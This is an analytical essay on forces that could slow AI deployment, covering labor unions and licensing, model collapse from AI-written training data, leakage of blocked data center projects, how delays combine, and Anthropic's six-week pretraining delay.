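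Unions also disagree about AI. Electricians and carpenters could delay data centers by refusing to build them, but they have gained more from the boom than almost any other workers. Mills Rodrigo reports that private nonresidential construction spending outside data centers fell by nearly 8 percent in the year to June 2026, while data centers brought one Northern Virginia electricians' local hundreds of new apprentices. Building unions have fought data center moratoriums, and a coalition of 14 of them has a training partnership with OpenAI. More data centers therefore give more workers a reason to defend them, which creates a reinforcing loop within the labor movement.

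### Licensed work and driverless trucks

Licensing covers more American workers than unions do. About a fifth hold a license, including doctors, lawyers and many accountants, whose work AI can increasingly do. State boards can act against an unlicensed service without workers having to strike. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after state bar officials warned of prosecution. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Neither action stopped people from asking an ordinary chatbot about their legal or emotional problems.

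Employers can comply with licensing rules by having a licensed professional approve the AI's work. Suppose a consultation takes a doctor 15 minutes, while checking an AI's version takes three. If the price falls in proportion to the doctor's time, it drops to a fifth of what it was. With an elasticity of demand of 0.6, patients buy 2.6 times as many consultations (5^0.6), and doctors spend about half as many hours on them as before. The licensing rule preserves about half of the doctors' work, but AI takes part in every consultation, and the rule mainly stops the price from falling further.

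The Teamsters union has backed a similar rule for trucks. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck. Unlike a doctor who checks many consultations, a driver can sit in only one truck, so the rule would have removed most of the savings from automation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and vetoed a similar one in 2024. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, although it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. A California law would have protected drivers there without stopping the trucks in Texas. The Teamsters have also campaigned in cities, including Boston, where the council considered requiring a human operator in driverless cars in 2025.

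### Workers as voters

Workers without a union or a license can still vote, and unions help organize them. In the November midterms, union workers favored Democrats by 22 percentage points, according to a CNBC poll cited in the UCLA Institute for Research on Labor and Employment's *Weekly Labor Reads* (2026). But few of the bills that unions support would directly limit automation. The No Robot Bosses Act, for example, would restrict how employers use software to manage and dismiss people. It would not stop employers from replacing them. The Faster Labor Contracts Act, which the House passed in June 2026 (McNicholas and Wich, *U.S. House could soon pass legislation making it easier for workers*, 2026), would help newly formed unions get a first contract, which could include AI terms.

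Politicians can also respond to job losses by compensating people, which eases anger without restricting deployment. Garekar reports that Washington was considering government stakes in AI companies. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run a more generous system of unemployment benefits and retraining. This would weaken the feedback by giving displaced workers less reason to resist AI, but also strengthen it by making their unions stronger.

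### What happens as workers lose leverage

The main objection to expecting much from worker resistance is that automation removes the people who could resist. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Suppose AI has automated a share x of the jobs in an occupation. The number of people with a grievance grows with x, while the number who can still strike is proportional to 1 − x. If the pressure on employers depends on both, it is proportional to

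x(1 − x)

Pressure from workers peaks when half the jobs have been automated, and it is no stronger at 90 percent automation than at 10 percent. Beyond the peak, further automation weakens resistance, so the feedback loop reinforces the growth of automation instead of limiting it. The peak comes earlier if employers can keep operating through a strike with a small remaining staff.

Both sides in the recent negotiations seem to have understood this. Labor Notes reports that port employers want automation partly to reduce the effect of strikes. The actors' 2026 agreement prohibits studios from using a performer's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work (Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026)). The clause covers replicas but not synthetic performers, which may be the greater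 threat in a long strike.

The dockworkers are also the best counterexample. Shipping containers eliminated most of their jobs after the 1950s, but the remaining workers could still close a port, so the union kept its power with far fewer members. The formula leaves this out because it includes the number of workers but not how badly the employer needs each one. The union used its power to get workers a share of the gains, but containers still took over. From 1960 it negotiated royalties on containers, three of which are now $1 per ton each. Together they add $30 for a container holding 10 tons, on a shipping bill that often exceeds $1,000.

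Programmers and office workers can't close ports by striking, as dockworkers can, and their employers can often send the work elsewhere during a strike. People who lose their jobs can no longer strike but can still vote, although unemployed people tend to vote less. If AI displaces large numbers of these workers, resistance will probably move from workplaces to elections, where the response is slower but can apply to a whole country. The writers', actors' and dockworkers' contracts all expire between May and September 2030. If those unions win equally strict terms then, when employers have much better AI, that will be some evidence against the objection that better AI weakens workers' bargaining power.

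## Training data contaminated by AI output

Contaminated training data could slow AI even if nobody objected to it, whereas neighbors, regulators, courts and workers restrain AI only when somebody objects. Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, and earlier models wrote a growing share of that text. More AI use puts more AI text online (+), which raises that text's share of the training data (+) and so lowers the quality of new models (−). When quality falls, so does use (+). The extreme outcome is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety. This loop would slow improvements in capability first, and would slow deployment only once customers noticed.

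### Why rare cases vanish first

A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a model learns people's heights, which roughly follow a normal distribution. It takes a sample of M heights and calculates their mean and their variance, the average squared distance from that mean. It then generates M new heights from the fitted curve, and the next model learns only from those. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so each calculated variance is too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After k rounds, the share of the original variance that remains is on average

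(1 − 1/M)^k ≈ e^(−k/M)

If M is 100, the variance shrinks by 1 percent a round, and 37 percent of it is left after 100 rounds. By then, the share of heights more than one original standard deviation from the model's mean has fallen from 32 to 10 percent, and the share more than three away has fallen from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. The model still produces plenty of ordinary heights but almost no very tall ones. Its mean also shifts at random, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation over those 100 rounds.

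Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the average variance over many runs then stays constant, yet the variance in every run still shrinks to zero. A variance that rises by 10 percent in one round and falls by 10 percent in the next ends up 1 percent lower. A few runs whose variance grows very large keep the average from falling.

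The collapse takes roughly M rounds, so it is very slow for large samples. Rare items disappear much sooner. If each model copies the word frequencies in its training text, the formula of Suresh and colleagues gives a word that appears once in the original text about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, compared with 82 percent for a word that appears ten times.

### The experiment that raised the alarm

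*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made the idea widely known. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into short passages and used the model to predict how each would continue, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to produce another, and so on for nine generations.

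Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When each generation's training data also included a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

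The second result is more relevant because no developer has to throw away all human writing, but those models also trained for twice as long, which may explain part of the difference. The study's method of generating text probably exaggerated the damage too. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so removes unusual wording before the next model trains on the text, whereas chatbots usually pick words partly at random.

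### What happens when the old data stays

In the most important reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the earlier studies had mostly replaced the old data in each round, whereas on the internet new text is added to the old.

They compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from d inputs. Each round adds T data points with random noise of variance σ². If new data replaces old, the error of the nth model is

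σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulates, the error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Data from round i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the pool at that point, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much, and the squared error grows by only 1/i². The table gives errors as multiples of the first model's error, with a last column for comparison in which all the added data is real:

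| Models trained | AI data replaces old data | AI data joins old data | Real data joins old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | About 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | About 0.01 |

Accumulating data prevents collapse, but a model trained on a hundred times as much data still ends up slightly worse, whereas that much real data would have made it far better. So even if the error stays bounded, a developer who was counting on new web text to improve its models could face a serious slowdown.

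Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed with the formula. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short children's stories. The error rose every round when each new model trained only on the previous model's output, and stayed the same or fell when that output was added to the existing stories. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested later rounds of training on AI text rather than the first step from human to AI text. When data accumulated, the error also held steady for a model that generates molecules. It still rose slowly for a model that generates faces, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

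Accumulation does not always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero, but also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

### Can a little AI text spoil the rest?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They found that if AI text makes up even 1 percent of the training data, adding more data eventually stops helping. In the simplest version of their model, with plenty of data, the error cannot fall below

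p² × (the error of a model trained only on AI text)

where p is the AI share. The reason is that the model settles between the truth and the AI version of it. If the AI data is wrong by 10 units and makes up 1 percent of the total, the model ends up wrong by 0.1, and its squared error is 0.01 instead of 100.

Few users would notice the error floor when AI text makes up 1 percent of the training data, because it is one ten-thousandth of the error from training on AI text alone. The floor rises to about a seventeenth of that error at 24 percent and a quarter at 50 percent. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, although it may harm models beyond a certain size less.

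*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) studies a case closer to the real web, in which every round adds both human and AI data and the developer can't tell them apart. Using the normal distribution again, it proves that the model converges on the truth as long as each batch contains any fixed share of real data. But learning slows down once more than half of each batch is AI-made. The setup implies that halving the squared error takes twice as much data when all of it is real, four times as much when 75 percent is AI-made, and 32 times as much when 90 percent is AI-made.

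These two results seem to contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about the AI data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume the data keeps the same errors forever, while Turgeman and Tirer assume each better model generates better data. Real models are somewhere in between. Their factual accuracy has improved a great deal since 2022, but some habits of style have lasted through several generations.

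The dispute is partly about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare cases. Two teams disagreed about the same chart, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other disagreed because it had then stopped rising.

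Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline but think models will lose some rare cases. Two of them had also worked on the accumulation paper, so they were not neutral, but it is hard to dispute their main point that existing web data isn't deleted after a model is trained. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still claims that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. The claim about recovery can be true only for a developer who has lost the original data, since anyone who kept it can train again.

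*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives the most useful definition of collapse for forecasting. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. This is close to the test for whether a feedback loop constrains deployment. Under this definition, a model could be better than all its predecessors and still suffer from contamination.

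### How much of the web AI has written

Several groups have tried to measure the contamination. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and corrected for AI detectors' errors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, ran one detector on English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published English websites. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports the search marketing firm Graphite's count of new articles.

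| What the study counted | Source | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | 24% |
| English-only pages | Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | 33% |
| English pages | Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | 10% |
| English pages published since ChatGPT | Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | Over a third |
| New English websites | Dolezal and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 35% |
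| New articles | Axios | 2025 | About half |

The two estimates for English pages differ by a factor of three, even though both teams used the same detector. Pew counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues included pages that AI had edited and allowed for AI text that detectors miss. Both found rapid growth. In the larger study, the AI share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. At that pace, it would reach half of all pages in late 2029. New pages may already be near the point where learning starts to slow in Turgeman and Tirer's model. Still, Axios notes that Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026.

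AI text is also more common on less prominent sites. It appears on 27.5 percent of pages on the least-linked sites, 11.6 percent on the most-linked ones, and only about 6 percent of American university and government pages. A developer that favors well-known sites therefore collects much less of it. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, but found no significant evidence that factual errors had become more common as AI text spread. This fits the early stage of the bell-curve example, in which variety declines while typical cases look fine.

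### How developers adapt

Developers choose what to train on, and they already have copies of the web from before ChatGPT, which training doesn't use up. They also filter new pages for quality and pay for human writing. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, which is about what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in half a day.

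Even crude filtering would cause only a modest delay. If a developer discarded every page with AI text, it would lose 24 percent of the web. If its training sets normally double in size every year, that loss would set it back by about five months, or by a year once the AI share reached half. These estimates are probably too high, because many AI-edited pages are still useful and text is only one of the things that improve a model. However, real filters miss some AI text and discard some human writing.

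Developers also train on AI text deliberately. Synthetic data made up about 40 percent of the training mix for Phi-4, a model Microsoft released in 2024. Such data can improve a model if something outside the model checks the data. In the bell-curve example, no new information enters after the first round. But suppose a model solves a certain kind of math problem 20 percent of the time. If it makes ten attempts, it has an 89 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution. A program can keep only the correct solutions, and the next model can learn from them to succeed more often.

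Meta reported in 2024 that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming examples didn't help and could even make it worse. The examples became useful after Meta ran the generated code and used the results to correct them. Reinforcement learning similarly checks a model's output, by letting it practice tasks and rewarding success. Dolezal and colleagues expect contamination to affect mainly the first stage of training, on web text, because later stages rely mostly on newly made data or this kind of practice.

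But checking has limits. If a model solves a type of problem only once in a thousand tries, ten attempts have about a 1 percent chance of producing a correct solution to train on, so the new training set consists mostly of problems the model could already solve. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. Training on accumulated synthetic data tended to strengthen the math skills the model was already good at and weaken the others. An average score can hide this kind of loss. For many subjects, such as the history or customs of a small country, there is also no program that can check an answer.

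### Do better models refute the loop?

AI models have kept improving quickly while AI text has spread across the web. This refutes the prediction that contamination would soon make new models useless. It is weaker evidence against a mild effect, because models might have improved even faster on a cleaner web.

The gains are more likely a sign that developers have adapted to the problem than that it never existed. They have been largest in programming and mathematics, where developers depend least on fresh human text. Any harm from contamination should appear first in a model's knowledge of rare facts, its command of less common languages and the variety of its writing, which the best-known benchmarks hardly test.

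Direct evidence about released models is scarce because developers seldom disclose their training data. In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, trained small models on separate snapshots of the web. Phrases typical of ChatGPT had become much more common by the end of 2023, but models trained on the newest snapshots did no worse. At that time, AI text had reached only about 7 percent of .com pages, so the result may not hold today. A developer could settle the question by training two large models that differ only in whether their web text comes from before or after 2022, then comparing their knowledge of rare subjects. Until somebody publishes such a test, the most reasonable estimate is that contamination adds to the cost of preparing data but has barely slowed progress in capability, and has slowed deployment even less.

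### Music uploads and research papers

AI output also burdens institutions that sort human work. The music streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. In 2025, up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent, as when bots play a track to collect royalties. If that share still holds, real people's plays of AI tracks make up less than half a percent of all streams, so upload counts are a poor measure of how much AI music people hear.

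arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals review them, has had more trouble. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap. According to Times Higher Education, October still set a record, with 42,152 submissions. That is an increase of 4.4 percent, while doubling in two years works out to about 3 percent a month, so the cap had no obvious effect in its first month. Few scientists submit more than two papers a month, and a group can spread its papers among its members.

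These responses restrict where people can post AI output, but they hardly restrict AI use. A scientist who reaches arXiv's limit can keep writing with AI and post the paper elsewhere. The restrictions may even help AI developers, because a site that keeps out poor AI work remains a good source of training data.

### Fewer readers for human writing

Chatbots may also reduce the supply of new human writing. A person who gets an answer from a chatbot has less reason to visit the site it came from, and the site then earns less from advertising or attracts fewer volunteers. If the site publishes less as a result, later models have less human writing to train on.

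Some evidence supports the first steps. In March 2025, Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15 percent of those that didn't. Summaries appeared in 18 percent of searches. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they reduced total clicks by about 8 percent. They may have caused less, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human visits to the site had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, and partly blamed AI.

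The best evidence that people also write less comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared it with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was little help at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to those sites. The decline was not limited to duplicate or low-quality posts.

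Whether this weakens AI depends on what developers can use instead. For programming, they have code that computers can test and millions of conversations with their own users. News is harder to replace, since no archive or synthetic dataset contains yesterday's election result. Chatbots that search the web can find it only if somebody has reported it.

The AI industry could afford to pay for that reporting. American newspapers earned about $21 billion from advertising and circulation in 2022, roughly what Anthropic alone now spends on computing and infrastructure in six months. Some publishers already sell licenses or block the programs that collect text for AI companies, and the copyright suits will affect how much they can charge. Small sites have less bargaining power, and many will probably stop publishing before anyone offers to pay them. An AI developer also has little reason to support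 a site whose articles its competitors can collect for free.

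## Estimating the combined effect on AI deployment

Adding up the delays estimated so far overstates their combined effect, because several of the pressures hold back the same data centers or the same customers. Local opposition might delay growth in computing capacity by one to two months, scarce chips by about three months and a mild power shortage by six weeks. Late launches in Europe, liability and union contracts might each delay AI use by about a month. These delays add up to roughly nine months. A better method is to subtract the activity that reappears elsewhere, convert the remaining loss into time, and only then combine the pressures.

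### Where blocked activity goes

Leakage is the share of blocked activity that reappears in another place, form or company, so

net loss = gross loss × (1 − leakage)

If governments block 25 percent of planned capacity and leakage is 60 percent, the net loss is 10 percent. Leakage could be that high if 40 percent of the blocked projects moved to another county and a third of the rest went ahead on the same site with a different power source. (A third of the remaining 60 percent is 20 percent, which brings the total to 60.)

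The combined effect also depends on whose deployment the forecast covers. When a project moves from Virginia to Ohio, Virginia loses all of it but the US total stays the same. Similarly, Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops affected European farms much more than farms worldwide.

| Where it goes | Example | What is still lost |
|---|---|---|
| Another place | A developer builds in the next state | Time |
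| Another technique | Gas turbines replace a grid connection | Time and money |
| Another use | Chips meant for a banned service do research | The banned service |
| Another company or country | A rival trains the model that one company postpones | The first company's lead |

Moves within the United States are the best documented. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that experienced developers own land in several places and often withdraw before a formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a refusal. They then try a friendlier county or apply again with a different design. Counts of blocked projects, such as the 75 that Data Center Watch recorded in early 2026, therefore measure gross losses, without subtracting projects that are later approved elsewhere or in a new form.

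According to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026. Area Development, a magazine about choosing business sites, cites research that crowded grids are pushing developers into smaller markets, even though workers and suppliers are scarcer there. But S&P Global (2026) forecast that data centers' demand for utility power would still grow by 28 percent in Virginia that year, compared with 36 percent in Texas. Each state would gain about 3.6 gigawatts, because Virginia started from a higher level.

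There is less evidence of developers moving abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but a foreign campus counts as leakage only if the developer would otherwise have built at home. Abu Dhabi offered money and energy, and the announcement came before most of the American refusals. The American government can also limit such leakage, since exporting advanced chips to the Gulf requires its permission. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) still projects that much of the growth in data centers' power demand will occur in the United States and Europe.

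Developers are also changing how they get power. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that they are adopting technologies they once considered too unwieldy. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that projects planning to generate some or all of their own power make up less than 10 percent of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity.

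But a new technique can run into new obstacles. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in New Mexico that would run on gas turbines. State regulators found that the turbines could exceed the pollution limits the project had asked for, so in April 2026 the project switched to much cleaner fuel cells. The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In June, Oracle was promising delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues did not expect the site to have power until 2029. When capacity doubles every nine months, a two-year delay reduces a project's contribution at any given moment by 84 percent, which is not much better than a cancellation.

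Leakage also falls as restrictions spread. Suppose that local governments close a share b of all sites to data centers, and that each developer has one alternative site. The chance that the alternative is open is 1 − b, which is the leakage rate, so the net loss of capacity is b². Closing 25 percent of sites then removes about 6 percent of capacity, while closing 80 percent removes 64 percent. A leakage rate measured in 2026, when most counties still accepted data centers, would be too high for a forecast in which most counties refuse them.

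### From lost capacity to lost time

With capacity doubling every nine months, a 10 percent net loss means a delay of 1.4 months under the time-lost formula. Without leakage, the loss would be the full 25 percent and the delay would be 3.7 months.

The estimate of 1.4 months holds only if relocated projects open on time. If they open a year late, about 60 percent of their capacity is missing at any moment. Relocated projects make up 15 percent of planned capacity, so this adds 9 percentage points to the net loss and raises the delay to 2.7 months. Moving a project can therefore delay deployment almost as much as losing it.

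A lower growth rate can delay deployment far more than a one-time loss of capacity. If capacity grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold for three years, it reaches 5.8 times its starting level instead of 15.6 times. At the faster rate, it would have reached 5.8 times about 13 months earlier. To cause the same delay all at once, a government would have to remove 63 percent of all capacity. If growth stays at the lower rate, the delay increases by more than four months every year.

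Few of the pressures on AI could slow growth that much. Restrictions would have to prevent 47 percent of the construction that would otherwise happen in the first year, 62 percent in the second and 72 percent in the third. With 60 percent leakage, even refusing every project would prevent only 40 percent. Anyone forecasting a lasting slowdown therefore has to explain why developers would run out of alternatives or no longer want to build.

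### Shortages overlap, grievances accumulate

A working data center needs chips, power and permission. If chips are scarcer than sites, only the chip shortage limits construction, so the losses from the two shortages do not add up, because a company can send its chips to whichever sites are ready. A permit or a grid connection belongs to one site, so the combined loss from missing permits and missing power depends on how much they overlap. If 20 percent of sites have no permit and 20 percent have no power, the loss is 20 percent if they are the same sites, 36 percent if the two problems are unrelated and 40 percent if no site has both problems.

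Under the rule, the combined delay is closer to three months than to nine. Scarce chips account for three months, and the delays from opposition and power mostly fall within those three. While chips are scarce, weaker demand in Europe or in regulated professions also adds little delay, because other customers take the chips. Ending the chip shortage would remove only about half of the combined delay, because a lack of sites or power would then hold companies back.

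Political pressures can be stronger in combination, because voters with different grievances against AI can support the same candidate. Suppose that 35 percent of voters would back restrictions because of their power bills and 30 percent because of layoffs. If the two grievances are unrelated, 54.5 percent of voters have at least one of them, which is enough to win even though neither group is a majority. If everyone worried about layoffs is also worried about their bills, support stays at 35 percent. A forecaster can't distinguish these cases from polls that report each concern separately, and should look for the share of voters who have at least one.

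One election can also change the rules in several places at once. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned data center capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November midterms. That is nearly twice what American AI data centers might need by 2030, so many of these projects would never have opened anyway. The location of the risk is more worrying for developers than its size, because these are some of the states they would move to if Virginia turned them away.

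An example with two events shows how much such connections matter. Suppose that over the next few years there is a 20 percent chance that anger about power bills leads several large states to halt construction, and a 20 percent chance that anger about layoffs leads Congress to restrict AI. Either event alone removes about a quarter of capacity and delays deployment by four months. If both happen, developers have few places left to go, and growth falls to 1.8-fold for three years, a delay of 13 months. When both events have the same probability p, the chance that both happen is

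p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the events are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together.

| Outcome | Delay | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | None | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Only one happens | 4 months | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Both happen | 13 months | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Average delay | – | 1.8 months | 2.2 months | 2.6 months |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 adds less than two weeks to the average delay but triples the chance of a delay longer than a year. It also raises the chance that neither event happens. The average changes only because the two events together cause a longer delay than the sum of their separate delays. If the combined delay were eight months, equal to that sum, the average would be 1.6 months at any correlation.

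These probabilities are invented, and few people can intuitively judge a correlation of 0.5. It is easier to estimate how likely Congress would be to act if the states had already acted. That probability is 20 percent if the events are unrelated and 60 percent if their correlation is 0.5. A recession or a serious AI accident would raise both probabilities. Some connections work the other way. A halt in construction might stop electricity bills from rising and calm voters before Congress acts, and a federal law might override the state rules.

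### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's recent decision to postpone a training run is a good test of this method, because one group of forecasters quickly estimated its effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued that AI companies should slow down enough to manage the risks but should not stop. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company planned to use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

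The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate. On that estimate, about 94 percent of the delay did not carry over to dangerous capabilities.

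The gap arises mostly because research continues while the training run waits, so a long delay to one step can have a small effect on overall progress. Anthropic's researchers still have their current models. As an illustration, if the next model would make them 6 percent more productive, six weeks without it would set them back about two and a half days. A run that starts in January can also use whatever they discover in the meantime.

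Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI research was accelerating, it would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. That is roughly ten times the effect of the one-time six-week delay, even though each wait is only a third as long. The effect is larger because a repeated wait lengthens every cycle of the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which lowers the growth rate.

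Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI). A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

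These estimates come from one model with wide uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project favors a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. These are reasons to test the estimates against other models, though they don't show that the estimates are wrong. The baseline is uncertain too. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished another training run and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, even two days would be too high.

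Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This is compatible with Lifland's figure, since a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting problem, in which each company would be safer if all slowed down but falls behind if it slows down alone. OpenAI did pause its training for a time in 2026, after a security breach at Hugging Face.

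In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stronger policy that would also stop companies from moving their chips to other research. It would limit the share of computing power that a company may spend on making its models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. In one of their examples, a company cuts this research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. The increase for customers would equal 13 months of growth at the recent rate. A policy that slows capability can therefore speed up deployment, at least until customers start to feel the lack of better models.

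The six-week delay itself has almost no effect on installed capacity. Anthropic's chips keep running, and customers may get the next model up to six weeks late.

### How well did Sightline's forecast do?

In early 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due to open worldwide that year would not open by year's end. The firm had counted at least 16 gigawatts of capacity across about 140 projects, so the forecast implied that 8 to 11 gigawatts would open on time. The year is not over, so any judgment of the forecast's accuracy is provisional.

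The forecast had a reasonable basis. Latitude Media reports that 26 percent of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, and that a quarter of those due in 2026 had not disclosed how they would get power. Goldman Sachs expected only about 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, which falls within Sightline's range.

Sightline's figures did not fit together well, however. It found only 5 gigawatts under construction and said that building usually takes 12 to 18 months. If both were true, about 11 of the 16 gigawatts, or 69 percent, should have been late. To reach even 8 gigawatts, developers would have had to finish 3 gigawatts of projects that Sightline had not found under construction. Sightline had most likely missed some construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who used satellite images, found that two large cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts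 in the United States. Their forecasts of how much capacity North American developers would have running by the end of 2026 had changed by less than 5 percent in six months. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, but others can check the satellite evidence.

Their other objection is about which projects belong on the list. Many companies announce huge sites with no customer, equipment or grid connection, and SemiAnalysis had never expected these to open in 2026. A list with many such projects will have a high share of late ones, even if serious developers are on schedule. Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 gigawatts of new capacity in the first quarter and expected 11.5 more by December. Goldman also assumed many delays, but its total is still above Sightline's range, so it must have started from a larger list. To reach that total, capacity would also have to open about 75%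 faster after March than it did in the first quarter.

So Sightline was probably right that a large share of the projects on its list would be late, but its forecast of how much capacity would open was less reliable. TechSpot misreported the forecast by describing the late projects as American and as "delayed or canceled", although Sightline's figure was global and covered only lateness. According to Patrizio, a firm called Currence published a report in July with the same figures of 777 tracked facilities, 16 gigawatts due and 5 under construction. The two reports almost certainly used the same data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

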